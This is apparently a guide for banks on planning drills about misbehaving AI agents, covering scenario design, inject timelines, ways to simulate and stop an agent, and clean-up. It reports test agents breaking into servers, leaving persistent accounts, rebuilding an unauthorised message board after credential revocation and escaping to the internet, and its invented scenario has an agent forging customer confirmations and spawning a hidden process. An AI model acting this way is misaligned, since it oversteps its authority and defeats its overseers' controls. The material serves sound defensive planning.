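| The firm's own agent exceeds its authority | Outgoing payments | A clerk notices odd payments that passed every check | Whether to stop a service that seems to be working | Noticing misuse of a valid login and acting on it |
| An outsider manipulates the firm's agent | Supplier payments | A supplier asks where its money is | Whether to freeze every record the agent has changed | Tracing what the agent read and altered |
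| An outside agent attacks the firm | Online banking | Many minor security alerts on a Saturday | Whether to disconnect from other firms | Detecting and isolating an intruder quickly |
| Agents at several firms, built on one model, err together | Trading in one market | Prices jump without any news | Whether to warn others before knowing the cause | Coordinating with competitors and authorities |
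| A provider withdraws a model at short notice | Fraud screening | An error message or an email from the provider | Whether to hold payments or send them unscreened | Running the fallback |

A scenario in which the firm's own agent goes wrong needs a believable reason for its behaviour, and OpenAI's investigation provides one. The agents behaved worst on tasks that may have been impossible. Forlini reports that 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed on an unauthorised message board came from the hardest 22 per cent. A planner can recreate this pressure by giving the agent a target it can't meet within the rules, such as the invented bank's noon deadline for the repair queue. Galletti (2026) argues in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an unexpected action in pursuit of an assigned goal may be hard to spot in real time, and that the problems can compound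 as the agent keeps working. The on-call staff at OpenAI received an alert and still let the test run. Participants should therefore get a first sign of trouble that a sensible person might dismiss.

In the Bank of England's 2022 cyber stress test, an attacker helped by a malicious insider changed payee details at two firms at once to redirect payments, according to Financial Institutions News (2023). A planner can adapt this scenario by replacing the insider with a manipulated AI agent. For example, the agent might have changed 2,000 supplier records in the three weeks since it first read the attacker's text, with perhaps a dozen of the changes being fraudulent. If the bank freezes all 2,000 records, many honest suppliers go unpaid, but if it freezes only those it has confirmed as fraudulent, it may send more money to the thief while it checks the rest.

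Speed matters most when an outside agent attacks. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, cites an average "breakout time" of 29 minutes for criminal attacks in 2025, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first system it enters to another. A scenario in which the intruder reaches a second system after half an hour is therefore about average, even if it seems extreme to a bank whose on-call engineer needs forty minutes to log in. The first signs can also be ambiguous. *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (Hale, 2026) reports a problem that makes a good opening for a scenario, because an unknown agent in a customer's account could belong to a thief or be paying bills at the customer's request.

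In the shared-model family of scenarios, no single firm can see the whole problem. When trading agents herd, for example, each firm's agent might stay within its limits while all of them sell the same bond. One bank can rehearse its own part, with exercise control playing the rest of the market, but it won't learn how its competitors would really behave. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the Bank is considering AI as the subject of its next system-wide scenario but has not yet decided.

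A firm can lose access to a model even when no agent has misbehaved. In 2026 a US government export control directive led Anthropic to disable access to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign users. Crisanto and colleagues report that the government was concerned about a way round the safeguards on Fable 5, and lifted the control after Anthropic added a new safeguard. A London bank could have lost an agent this way through no fault of its own. If a second provider's model is available, someone has to decide whether to use it before the bank has tested it.

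One family of scenarios can lead to another. If a faulty update makes agents at five banks go wrong, the provider may withdraw the model from everyone, including a sixth bank whose agent was working well.

### Raising the severity

Supervisors can say fairly precisely how severe some stress test scenarios are. They can do this for clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and bear the loss if one of them can't pay. The Bank of England's *2024 CCP Supervisory Stress Test* used a market scenario as severe as the worst in each clearing service's history. A&O Shearman's *Key elements of the 2025 CCP Stress Test* describes the following year's scenario as equivalent to a one-in-3,500 event. Such estimates rest on long records of market prices. The public record of agents breaking into other companies is only a few months old, which is too short to support a similar estimate for a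 rogue agent.

A planner can adjust a scenario's severity step by step. *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (Mackinnon and Benjamin, 2025), a letter from two Bank of England directors to firms, lists nine "severity amplifiers" in an annex: duration, timing, scale, stakeholders, nature, news, market, media and poor mitigation. Most adapt easily to scenarios involving AI agents.

Duration and timing are the simplest parts of a scenario to change. If a payment agent develops a fault at ten on a Tuesday, staff have most of a working day to respond, but the same fault an hour before the payment system closes may leave no time to send corrections. A Saturday start is also a fair test, because the Hugging Face intruder moved through internal systems over a weekend.

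Scale is the number of datasets, firms or systems involved. Mackinnon and Benjamin point out that uncertainty about scale also adds complexity. An agent known to have altered 400 records may be easier to handle than one that has altered somewhere between 40 and 4,000. Stakeholders are the people affected, and an incident is more demanding when there are many of them or when ordinary customers can see the problem. Late wages for 300 care workers will bring more telephone calls than a late transfer between two banks, even if the transfer is much larger.

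The cause of an incident can change how other firms behave. They may wait while a bank repairs a software fault, but a confirmed cyberattack makes them more likely to cut their connections, and reconnecting then takes longer. In a drill involving an AI agent, a planner could let participants believe for two hours that they have a simple fault, then give them evidence that an outsider had manipulated the agent. The damage stays the same, but the bank now has to deal with firms that no longer want its payments.

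External news and market conditions can make an incident worse. An unrelated bank failure that morning would make customers more likely to assume the worst about late payments, and volatile markets would raise the cost of each hour's delay. Media coverage can help or hinder the response, depending on how accurate it is and how journalists frame the incident.

Poor mitigation means that an attempted remedy fails or only partly works, which reduces confidence in the next attempt. When Hugging Face staff first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because these contained real attack commands. The company had to use a model running on its own machines instead. If a bank's incident plan relies on an AI tool to read thousands of log entries, exercise control could simulate the tool blocking the request.

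Using all nine at once would make the scenario implausible. If a planner adds three unrelated misfortunes, each with a one-in-ten chance of falling on the day of the incident, only one incident in a thousand would have all three. Participants will sense that the scenario is contrived and stop treating their decisions as real. Related misfortunes are much easier to believe because one leads to the others. If the incident starts on a weekend, for example, fewer staff are working, so detection is slower and there are more records to check on Monday.

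The 2024 test used few variations. Firms considered a suspected attack on the settlement of transactions, then a confirmed attack, then a longer one. Mackinnon and Benjamin note that variations can show how responses depend on the assumptions without rerunning the whole test. A bank could add a variation in the last hour of a drill by asking participants what they would have done if the agent had been active for three days instead of three hours.

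Sooner or later an engineer will object that an existing control would have prevented the incident, and the engineer may be right. The Bank of England's 2022 cyber stress test avoided this argument by assuming that the disruption had already happened. According to *Thematic findings 2022 cyber stress test*, the test didn't examine the controls that prevent or detect an incident, and firms could adapt the scenario to their own systems as long as they kept it equally severe. A drill about an AI agent can follow most of this approach. Exercise control can stipulate that one preventive control has failed, but it should stipulate nothing about detection, because the drill is meant to measure how long detection takes. If an engineer shows that the agent can't schedule payments more than a day ahead, the planners should replace that detail with an equally severe consequence.

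### The objection from commoner failures

One objection to exotic scenarios is that banks suffer from bad data and computer outages much more often than from rogue agents. Exotic drills take time away from these common problems, and executives who have just watched a dramatic simulation may fund the wrong repairs. Good evidence supports this objection. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes British regulators' finding in 2025 that live tests still revealed gaps in firms' "foundational cyber defenses". The Bank of England's 2026 stress test is about a cloud failure.

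Even attacks that make heavy use of AI often depend on ordinary weaknesses. Crisanto and colleagues describe one attacker who used two commercial AI systems to breach nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Standard measures, such as patching software and changing credentials regularly, could have fixed many of the weaknesses the attacker exploited.

The best way to compare the common failures with the five families is to score both on the same scales. The table below does this for the invented bank, which has recently rehearsed an outage and a bad payment file. Each score runs from 1 to 3. For likelihood, 3 means the failure happens to some bank most years, 2 means it has happened at least once in live use or in tests, and 1 means there is no clear public case. For harm, 3 means other firms suffer too, 2 means the bank's customers wait or the bank loses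 serious money, and 1 means one team can fix the problem the same day. For learning value, 3 means the bank has never rehearsed anything like it and a drill could answer its main questions, 2 means the bank has rehearsed something similar or a drill could answer only some of those questions, and 1 means the bank has recently rehearsed the same thing and fixed what it found.

| Scenario | Likelihood | Harm | Learning value | Product |
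| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad data in a payment file | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Outage at a cloud provider | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Own agent exceeds its authority | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Outsider manipulates the agent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Outside agent attacks the bank | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Agents at several firms err together | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Provider withdraws a model | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The bank's own agent and the outside attacker both score 12, ahead of the outage. This ranking depends heavily on the learning value column. If the bank had never rehearsed an outage, the outage would score 27 and the bad payment file 18, and either would be a better use of the day than a rogue agent drill. So the objection is right about a bank that hasn't practised the basics, but it weakens each time the bank practises them.

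The numbers are crude. If the executives rate the likelihood of their own agent exceeding its authority at 1, that scenario's product falls to 6 and the outage moves ahead of it. Debating the scores and writing down the reasons for each is more useful than trusting the ranking. A planner who has already decided on a rogue agent can also put that scenario first by adjusting a single number, which is a reason to have someone from outside the AI team fill in the table.

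A drill in which the bank stops its own agent also tests manual processing, backlog handling and customer messages, all of which the bank would need in an ordinary outage. An outage drill doesn't test the decision to stop a service that looks healthy, because the service has already stopped.

### When everyone guesses the cause

A poor scenario is usually recognizable from its first inject, a piece of information or an event that exercise control gives participants at a planned moment. If the first inject is "the AI repair agent is behaving strangely", everybody knows the cause, and the team goes straight to the kill switch. The bank then records a very short diagnosis time that measures only how long the team took to read the inject.

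A better first inject might be a call from a branch, where a builder's merchant says the bank has paid the same invoice twice. The merchant's customer may have sent the instruction twice, a file may have been loaded again after a network fault, a clerk may have made a mistake, or the agent may have gone wrong. The more common failures are useful even in a drill about agents, because staff would reasonably suspect them first. Staff at Hugging Face had a harder problem because they knew an agent was attacking them but not whose it was, and its owner contacted them as a worried customer.

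Planners can easily check in advance how obvious the cause is by showing the first inject to five colleagues who won't take part and asking each to write down the most likely cause. If all five write "the agent", the inject needs rewriting. If none of them mentions the agent even after the third inject, the cause is too hard to find, and participants will spend the day looking for it instead of making decisions.

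Staff may work out the cause before they read the inject. A calendar invitation titled "AI incident exercise" reveals it two weeks early, as does the presence of the agent's whole engineering team on the day. A neutral title such as "payments exercise" helps, though staff who have done two of these drills will suspect the agent anyway. The bank could therefore run some drills in which the agent is not the cause. If a bad data file is causing duplicate payments, a team that switches off the agent within five minutes stops a working service while the duplicate payments continue.

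## Writing the timeline and simulating the agent

A scenario is an outline, so participants soon ask about details it leaves open, such as which payments went out, whose login was used to release them, and what happens if someone disables that login. Exercise control needs consistent answers, including for steps the planners never expected anyone to take.

### The ground truth

Planners write the ground truth first. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (HSEEP, 2020), the US government's manual for planning exercises, describes it as the details that must stay consistent for a scenario to remain realistic. During the exercise, a "ground truth advisor" checks that they stay consistent. A table in the manual lists all participants as recipients of the ground truth document, but sharing it with staff would spoil a drill in which they have to find the cause. An American template,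 the *Controller/Evaluator Handbook*, instead puts it in the papers for controllers and evaluators, which suits an agent drill better.

In the invented bank's next drill, the ground truth begins on a Monday with 2,500 payments on hold. Some customers haven't confirmed theirs yet, and others have asked the bank to wait. The repair agent's target is to empty the queue by noon, and its login lets it record that a customer has confirmed a payment. At 09:00 the agent starts recording confirmations that no customer gave and releasing the payments at 40 a minute. The payments average £5,000, and each is below the agent's £10,000 limit. At 09:10 the agent sets up a second process inside the payment system and hands it a fifth of the work. The total stays at 40 a minute, but 8 of those releases no longer depend on the agent's login.

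These figures determine what every screen must show. By 09:22 the agent has released 880 payments, so 1,620 should remain on hold. If a planner mistyped that number and the simulated dashboard showed 1,900, a careful clerk might spend ten minutes trying to explain the difference of 280 payments.

*The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology* (Zacharis, Sarri and colleagues, 2026), the EU cybersecurity agency's guide to exercises, also recommends writing down the "state of the world", meaning what happened in the days or weeks before the drill starts. Participants do receive this part. The bank's staff learn in their briefing that the payments department is getting new laptops this month, a seemingly minor detail that they will need at about half past nine.

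### The master list of injects

The planners then turn the ground truth into a master list, an ordered list of what exercise control will send and what it expects participants to do. HSEEP's manual gives each entry ten fields: number, scenario time, type of entry, means of delivery, sender, recipient, message, expected response, the objective it serves and notes. The *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form*, a blank form from Massachusetts, has separate boxes for the expected and the actual time. These are worth copying because if a controller calls four minutes late and nobody records it, the delay will be attributed to the staff who answer.

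The table shows the invented bank's list in shortened form. Its last column records one invented run of the drill.

| Time | Recipient and channel | Inject | Expected response | What the team did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 09:00 | Nobody | None. The unauthorised releases begin | None | Nothing |
| 09:08 | Payments team, dashboard | The number of held payments has fallen from 2,500 to 2,180 | Ask why it is falling so fast | The team leader was pleased and carried on |
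| 09:14 | Call handler, telephone | Customer complaint: a letting agent asked the bank to hold a £6,200 payment to a builder, and it has gone out | Find out who lifted the hold | The handler assumed that the hold had expired and told her so |
| From 09:15 | Payments clerks, release report | Hundreds of payments show a customer's confirmation but no record of a call | Open the report and raise an incident | A clerk opened it at 09:22 and rang the duty manager |
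| 09:26 | Security analyst, alert | False lead: a payments clerk logged in at 08:52 from an unfamiliar laptop | Ring the clerk | The analyst suspended the clerk's account. At 09:32 the clerk rang to say that the laptop was new |
| 09:34 | Engineer, log extract | Ambiguous evidence: the confirmations all came from a login that the agent shares with an accounting job, which is running late | Find a step that works whichever is at fault | The team argued, and at 09:41 the duty manager decided to stop the agent |
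| 09:47 | Engineer, access console | The console shows that the shared login no longer works | Check whether the releases have stopped | The engineer, who had just revoked the login, reported that the agent was off |
| 09:55 | Payments team, dashboard | 556 payments remain on hold, and the number is falling by 8 a minute | Look for anything the agent started | The team began to search |
| 10:05 | Head of payments, telephone | Contingency inject: another bank asks why it is still receiving odd payments | Look for anything the agent started | Exercise control didn't make the call, because the search was under way |
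| 10:15 | Engineer, payment system | The system shows that the second process has stopped | Look for evidence that nothing else is active | An engineer had found the process and cancelled it |

The list includes the release report as something staff can open, but exercise control doesn't send it to them. If a controller had handed the clerk the report at 09:22, the drill would have recorded a detection time of 22 minutes that the planners had chosen themselves. To measure detection, exercise control has to put the evidence where staff would normally find it and wait for them to notice it.

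By 09:34 staff at the bank have enough facts between them to suspect the agent, but no one person has them all. The call handler knows of a customer who never agreed to a payment. The clerk knows there are hundreds of such payments, and the engineer knows which login released them. The security analyst knows only about the laptop. Planners can check this with a grid showing what each role knows at each time, with a row for each role and a column for each time. If any one row is enough to identify the agent, the drill won't test whether people talk to each other.

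Participants should be able to disprove a false lead with ordinary effort. A call to the clerk, or a moment's thought about the briefing, would have ruled out the laptop within a minute. Instead, the analyst suspended an innocent person's account and the releases continued. A lead that nobody can rule out is unfair, and staff would be right to complain about it.

The log extract at 09:34 is ambiguous in a different way, because it fits a faulty agent, a faulty accounting job or an intruder with the shared login equally well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise in Washington that opened with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory and later added signs of foreign interference. The exercise concerned national security, and the account gives impressions rather than measurements, so it offers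 some precedent for building a drill around ambiguous evidence but doesn't show how well this works.

Zacharis and colleagues warn against decisions that are obvious or binary, without real consequences. The duty manager's choice at 09:41 meets that standard. Revoking the login also halts the accounting job. Shutting down the platform that the agents share would stop the fraud screening too. Holding every outgoing payment would stop all the bad releases at once but leave every other customer waiting. Zacharis and colleagues also warn that too many injects can paralyse a response. Eight messages in 75 minutes, spread over half a dozen people, is probably about right for a first drill.

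### Branches and dead ends

Participants won't follow the list. If the duty manager had held all outgoing payments at 09:30, for example, the dashboard could hardly have kept showing new releases.

Planners can write a separate script for each choice, but the number of scripts soon gets out of hand. Five yes-or-no decisions produce 32 possible paths. It is easier to keep track of the few facts that control the damage. In the invented bank's drill, the number of unauthorised releases a minute after 09:10 is

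*r* = *H* × (32*L* + 8*P*)

where *L* is 1 while the agent's login works, *P* is 1 while the second process runs and *H* is 1 unless staff have put all outgoing payments on hold. Otherwise each is 0. With everything running, *r* is 40. When the engineer revokes the login, *L* becomes 0 and *r* falls to 8. A controller with a spreadsheet can keep the dashboard right whatever the team does and in whatever order. The formula even covers a team that never finds the second process, which would run out of held payments shortly after 11:04. Written branches are then needed only for people, since a customer who has had her money back makes a different second call from one who hasn't.

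In *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source platform that works on a similar principle. Planners define milestones, which are conditions that are either true or false. When a team blocks an address on a simulated firewall, for example, a milestone becomes true and triggers the next inject, so each team moves at its own pace. From October 2024 to March 2026, the researchers ran 25 exercises this way with 743 trainees, most of them undergraduates.

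They found that designers had the most trouble getting used to milestones, because designers think in stories and forget to ask what happens if the expected action never comes. Trainees then miss a step that seemed obvious to the designer, the milestone stays false and the exercise freezes. The evidence is trainees' questionnaires and discussions among eight instructors, with no comparison group, and the trainees were students rather than bank staff. But an exercise can freeze this way whoever is playing. If the invented bank's 09:26 alert had waited for a clerk to open the release report, and no clerk had opened it, the security analyst would have had nothing to do all morning.

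The remedy in HSEEP's manual is the contingency inject, which exercise control keeps in reserve in case participants miss an important step. The 10:05 call from another bank is an example. If staff act sooner than the planners expected, the manual has controllers note the time and let play continue. A team that finds the second process at 09:49 is therefore not slowed down to preserve the 09:55 inject, because the early discovery is itself a result of the exercise.

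A dry run catches most of these problems. Zacharis and colleagues recommend delivering every inject to one place that only the planners can see. They treat this as separate from a communication check, in which each participant receives a single test message. For an agent drill, it also helps to have a colleague make the wrong choices on purpose during the dry run. She could suspend the clerk, ignore the dashboard and shut down the platform, and the planners would see whether the ground truth still specified what happens next.

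### Rules for compressed time

The invented bank runs the period from 09:00 to 10:15 in real time. To skip the four hours of backlog that follow, exercise control can stop play, announce that it is now 14:00 and tell each person what they would have learned in the meantime.

Jumps of this kind distort the exercise less than a fast clock does, provided exercise control follows a few rules. It never jumps while somebody is waiting for a reply, because the delay may be one of the exercise's findings. Every log entry shows both scenario time and real time. Nobody receives information earlier than they would in a real incident. For example, a full search of the agent's logs might take two hours at a real bank, but a simulated search tool returns its answer at once. If the engineer starts that search at 10:20, exercise control should hold the answer until after the jump. Otherwise, the team will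 make its 10:30 decisions using information it should not have until 12:20.

### Three ways to play the agent

So far, little more than a spreadsheet has been needed to represent the agent. But participants may want to read its logs, send it instructions or watch how it reacts, and then someone or something has to play the agent. A member of exercise control can play it, or the organisers can replay logs from an earlier test or run a live model in an isolated copy of the bank's systems. The table's entries are judgements, not measurements.

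| | Human in exercise control | Replay of recorded logs | Live model in an isolated copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Realism | Reacts to anything, but in a human way | Exact until staff do something the recording doesn't cover | Highest, if the model misbehaves at all |
| Repeatability | Low | High | Low |
| Fairness between firms | Depends on who plays | High, if each firm's records look familiar to its staff | Low, because one firm may face a cleverer run |
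| Safety | High | High | Depends on how good the isolation is |

The traditional method is to have a human play the agent. In HSEEP's *Exercise Plan* (2020), a template for exercise organisers, simulators play roles such as journalists or relatives semi-independently, following the master list under a controller's supervision. A human playing the agent can answer any question from the participants, but he can't release 40 payments a minute by hand, so he needs a program to produce the records while he decides what the agent does next. He will also tend to act like a cunning employee. For example, he may hide the second process because a guilty person would, whereas a real agent might have recorded it openly in a log that nobody reads.

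A person playing the agent can also be too busy to respond immediately. Vykopal and colleagues found that when several teams needed an instructor's response at the same moment, some waited while others moved on. If a supervisor ran one drill for six banks with one person playing all six agents, the bank that waited longest could get the worst time through no fault of its own.

A replay avoids this. Engineers let a copy of the agent misbehave in a test, save its logs and feed them into the simulated systems with new timestamps. Every team sees the same thing at the same second, which suits a supervisor who wants to compare firms or a bank that wants to compare its results from year to year. Software for running scripted exercises already exists. Vykopal and colleagues' platform stores each scenario in a text file so that organisers can repeat it under the same conditions. NTNU's *SDL Reference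 Guide* documents a language for scripting exercises on a cyber range, an isolated network where people practise attack and defence. Its injects can be technical, such as an attack from one machine on another, or non-technical, such as a news report.

However, the recording doesn't change in response to what the team does. If the recorded agent kept its login until 09:47 and this year's team revokes it at 09:30, the replay will show payments being released through a revoked login for 17 minutes. The bank can reduce the problem by using the formula to set how many payments go out and taking only their details from the recording. It should replace the customers' names before using those details. The replay is also only partly fair between firms, because engineers work more slowly with a log in another bank's format.

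The best argument for using a live model is that it could respond to the revoked login in ways nobody had planned for. But it may not misbehave on the day, and forty people would have given up that day for the drill. Organisers could instruct it to misbehave, but a model following that instruction may act quite differently from one that drifts beyond its authority while clearing a queue.

The stronger objection is safety, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also taking part in a test. An isolated copy of the bank's systems would need invented customers, credentials that work nowhere else and an off switch the agent can't reach. Many banks rent their models from a provider over the internet, so their copies would still need an outside connection to run the agent. A bank could run a model on its own machines instead, but if its real agent uses a different model, the drill loses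 some of the realism that justified the risk.

For most drills, a mixture of methods seems best. Some weeks beforehand, engineers run the live model as many times as it takes to get a useful failure, and save the logs from that run. On the day, exercise control replays the logs and uses the spreadsheet to keep the numbers right, and a human steps in when a participant does something the recording doesn't cover.

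### What AgentBnB adds

There is little evidence about language models in exercises, given the interest in them. In *AgentBnB*, Anwar and Liu (2025) tested a browser version of *Backdoors & Breaches*, a card game in which players choose procedures to uncover four hidden stages of a cyberattack. Language models play the human's teammates and a narrator. A separate assistant draws hints from 77 web pages and makes them less specific as the player improves. A procedure works on a roll of 11 or more on a twenty-sided die, so without a bonus it succeeds half the time.

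Four graduate students each played alone for about an hour and then filled in a questionnaire. On a five-point scale, their average intention to use the new version was 4.25, compared with 2.25 for the cards alone. Two thought the new version would prepare them better, one preferred the cards and one rated them equal. But the students didn't have the cards during the study, so they were partly comparing the software with something they imagined. All four got full marks on a three-question quiz, but this can't show that they learned anything, because nobody took the quiz beforehand and there was no comparison group without the models. One of the four also failed the attention check.

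Anwar and Liu acknowledge most of these limits and call the results formative. The pilot shows that the software ran and that a few students liked practising alone with it, so it could help a bank engineer rehearse the basics before a drill. It offers almost no guidance on playing a rogue agent, since its models were teammates and tutors. A die roll also determined whether a step succeeded, whereas in the invented bank's drill that should depend on what the systems would do. The hint assistant ran on GPT-4o, and far stronger models are now available, but using one wouldn't make up for a sample of four.

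Language models may be more useful before the drill than during it. Vykopal and colleagues found them good at rewriting emails in a character's voice, producing variants of an inject and spotting gaps in the milestones, but didn't find that they could replace human judgement on what an exercise should achieve or how hard it should be. The invented bank could use a model to write thirty different customer complaints, so that staff who took part last year don't recognise the letting agent.

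### Common faults and their signs

Players who have seen the script may reveal it by knowing something too early. If an engineer asks at 09:24 whether the agent has started any other processes, before anyone has seen which login was involved, he may have read the script or may simply be good at his job. To tell the difference, planners can change a harmless detail between the last draft and the drill. If the complaint came from a dentist only in the draft, anyone who mentions the dentist has seen it. The risk of a leak is greatest at a small bank where only two engineers understand the agent, because one of them may have to both plan the drill and play in it. HSEEP's manual says people in that position should take care not to reveal anything.

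Later injects can reveal the answer as easily as the first one. The 09:55 message in the table gives only a number that keeps falling. Wording such as "a process created by the repair agent is still releasing payments" would reveal the problem, its source and the remedy. Signs of this fault are that a team repeats the inject's words when it announces its diagnosis, or that every team reaches the diagnosis within a minute of the same message. Planners can test a suspect inject by removing it in the dry run. If their colleague can no longer solve the problem, the inject probably contained the whole diagnosis.

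Software can also make a drill too easy. On the platform that Vykopal and colleagues used, students can reach the simulated people only by email, according to *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (2026). That is reasonable in a classroom, but in a bank drill it would mean that participants never have to deal with unanswered phone calls.

Facilitators who rescue the team are hard to stop because they mean well. Suppose the engineer has reported the agent off by 09:50 and the team is starting to relax. The facilitator asks, "Are you sure that's everything?" The team starts searching at 09:51 and finds a second process. Without the question, it might not have searched at all. A rescue like this shows up in the log as an unscripted remark just before a breakthrough. In the room, participants watch the facilitator's face instead of their screens. Zacharis and colleagues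 recommend that facilitators decide in advance when to intervene and when to let people struggle. They also recommend logging every improvised inject with its exact time. An evaluator can then see that the team's unaided performance ended at 09:50.

Giving teams no help also has a drawback, because a team that spends the whole morning on the laptop never practises stopping the agent. The 10:05 call is fairer than a hint because the planners fixed its time and wording before they saw anyone struggle, and every team still stuck at 10:05 receives the same call from a character in the scenario. A team that needed the call can then continue the drill, and the log records that it needed it.

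## Testing how a firm stops an agent and keeps services running

In the invented bank's drill, the duty manager decided at 09:41 to stop the repair agent. She could have meant anything from lowering its payment limit to shutting down every agent running on the same model. The engineer revoked the agent's login, which halted an accounting job, but a second process kept releasing payments. A drill should test which kind of stop staff choose as well as how fast they carry it out.

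### Five ways to stop an agent

The table lists the options from narrowest to widest. The last column gives the invented bank's rules, and another firm might reasonably divide the authority differently.

| Option | What it stops | What it leaves running | What it breaks | Who may order it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow the agent's permissions | The actions staff have listed, such as releasing payments | The agent, and anything it does by another route | Little, but clerks must approve each payment | Payments team leader |
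| Pause the agent | Its next step | Payments it has already sent or scheduled, its other processes, and any intruder with its login | Payment repair | On-call engineer |
| Revoke its credentials | Whatever needs those credentials, including an intruder | Processes with their own access, and sometimes sessions that are already open | Payment repair and the accounting job that shares the login | Duty manager |
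| Isolate its systems | Traffic in and out of the platform the agents share | Processes inside the payment system, and payments that other banks have received | Payment repair, fraud screening and anything else on the platform | Head of payments |
| Stop every agent on the same model | The same fault elsewhere in the bank | Scripts and scheduled jobs that don't need the model | Every service that relies on those agents | Chief operating officer |

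Narrowing an agent's permissions suits a fault that staff understand. The bank could let the agent propose corrections and have a clerk release each one. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, similarly recommends that as soon as something looks wrong, the agent either wait for a person's approval or run in a trial mode in which its actions have no effect. The weakness of narrower permissions is that staff have to foresee what to forbid. The drill should also check when the change takes effect, because some systems read permissions only at login and an agent that is already logged in keeps its old ones.

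A pause keeps the agent's working memory intact for investigators, and staff can reverse it in seconds. But somebody has to find out whether each payment the agent has already sent is pending or complete, and whether it can still be stopped, as Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out. A pause can also interrupt the agent halfway through a job, for example after it has cancelled a faulty payment but before it has sent the corrected one. Dehghantanha advises that a stop should never depend on the agent finishing a risky action, and that clean-up steps should be safe to repeat. An engineer who isn't sure a step worked can then repeat it without cancelling anything twice.

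Revoking credentials works against both a faulty agent and an intruder using its login, so it is an attractive option while the cause is unclear. The damage to the accounting job was avoidable. In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, published interim advice that each agent should have its own identity and limited, short-lived credentials, according to SC Magazine UK. However, revocation does not block a route that needs no login. OpenAI's timeline of its July incident records that, after the company revoked its agents' credentials, an agent rebuilt their unauthorised message board through requests that the server accepted without credentials.

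Gulf News reports that the NCSC's advice on isolation covers not just the agent's machine but also the link between the agent and the infrastructure that runs its model. A bank that rents its model over the internet can block that connection. The agent then can't choose new steps, but its server stays up for investigators. However, a script that the agent wrote earlier doesn't need the model and will keep running.

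To stop every agent running on one model, the bank first needs a list of those agents. In a survey of 300 banking leaders by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft, 92 per cent said at least one large language model at their institution had been developed or was operating outside formal governance, according to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026). A list drawn from the official inventory would probably miss agents running on such a model. Drill organisers can test the list with little effort by giving the bank ten minutes to produce it and then comparing it with the bank's network traffic to the model provider.

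Even a complete list covers only the bank's own agents, and authorities have begun to discuss switches that they would control. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) covered Breeden's idea of stopping trading across a market, and Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, reported in September that the governor wanted an AI kill switch before rules arrive. A bank can't rehearse using a switch it doesn't control, but it can rehearse losing its agents without warning, which for its staff would be much like a provider withdrawing the model.

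### What the agent leaves behind

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's agents broke into an internal software server on 26 June, and one of them created a user account there that would remain after the test ended. Over the following week, the agents installed plugins that let them run commands on the server. Responders investigated an alert on 27 June but did not find the account and the plugins until 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had taken the server down.

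OpenAI then took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It removed a shared credential from new work and blocked the weak points it knew about. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. Blocking the known weak points was reasonable, but it didn't verify that the agents were contained. The agents that built the new message board had also been in training while the old one existed, so taking the server offline may not have removed what the model had learned. A bank that doesn't train its own models faces a milder version of this problem if its agent keeps notes between jobs.

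The invented bank's engineers can test whether staff look for what a stopped agent has left behind by planting examples in a copy of the bank's systems. They might plant a second process, a payment scheduled for 16:00, an access token, a clerk's copied password and a line of instructions in a file that another agent reads, without telling the responders how many items there are. If the responders find three and declare the incident contained, the bank learns which two checks are missing from its plan. The responders should search the payment system's records and the list of active logins, because the agent's console may show only what the agent did under its own name.

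The copied password is probably the hardest to find. Revoking the agent's login leaves the clerk's login working, and any activity under it looks like the clerk's. Some US banks are studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials, according to the Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times. The drill could usefully test whether anyone thinks to search for clerk logins from the agent's machine.

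Engineers often deal with a compromised server by wiping it and restoring a clean copy. That restores service quickly, but it can destroy the only record of what the agent did and what else it started. Dehghantanha recommends saving a snapshot of the agent's environment, its conversation history and memory, the documents it retrieved and its logs. The logs should be kept on a separate system where the agent can't change them.

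Stopping an agent quickly can conflict with preserving evidence, because the agent may keep sending money out while staff copy its disk. Firms usually pause the agent or cut its connections first, then copy everything, and wipe last. To check that the evidence survived, the bank can ask an engineer who did not take part in the drill to list every unauthorised payment from the saved logs. In the drill's timeline, the agent's own log accounts for 1,584 of these payments. The second process released another 520, worth about £2.6 million, which appear only in the payment system's records.

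### The cost of stopping

Once the agent is off, people have to do its work. At the invented bank, 600 rejected payments arrive each hour and staff can repair 200, so the backlog grows by 400 an hour. The bank tolerates a backlog of 2,400, which it reaches after six hours. In general, the time the bank has is

*T* = *Q* / (*a* − *c*)

where *Q* is the largest tolerable backlog, *a* is the number of payments that arrive each hour and *c* is the number staff can repair.

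The figure of 2,400 is the number of payments that arrive in four hours, which is the bank's impact tolerance. If clerks start at once and always take the oldest payment first, the payment at the front of the queue will have waited four hours when the queue reaches 2,400. A stop at 09:47 therefore gives the bank until 15:47.

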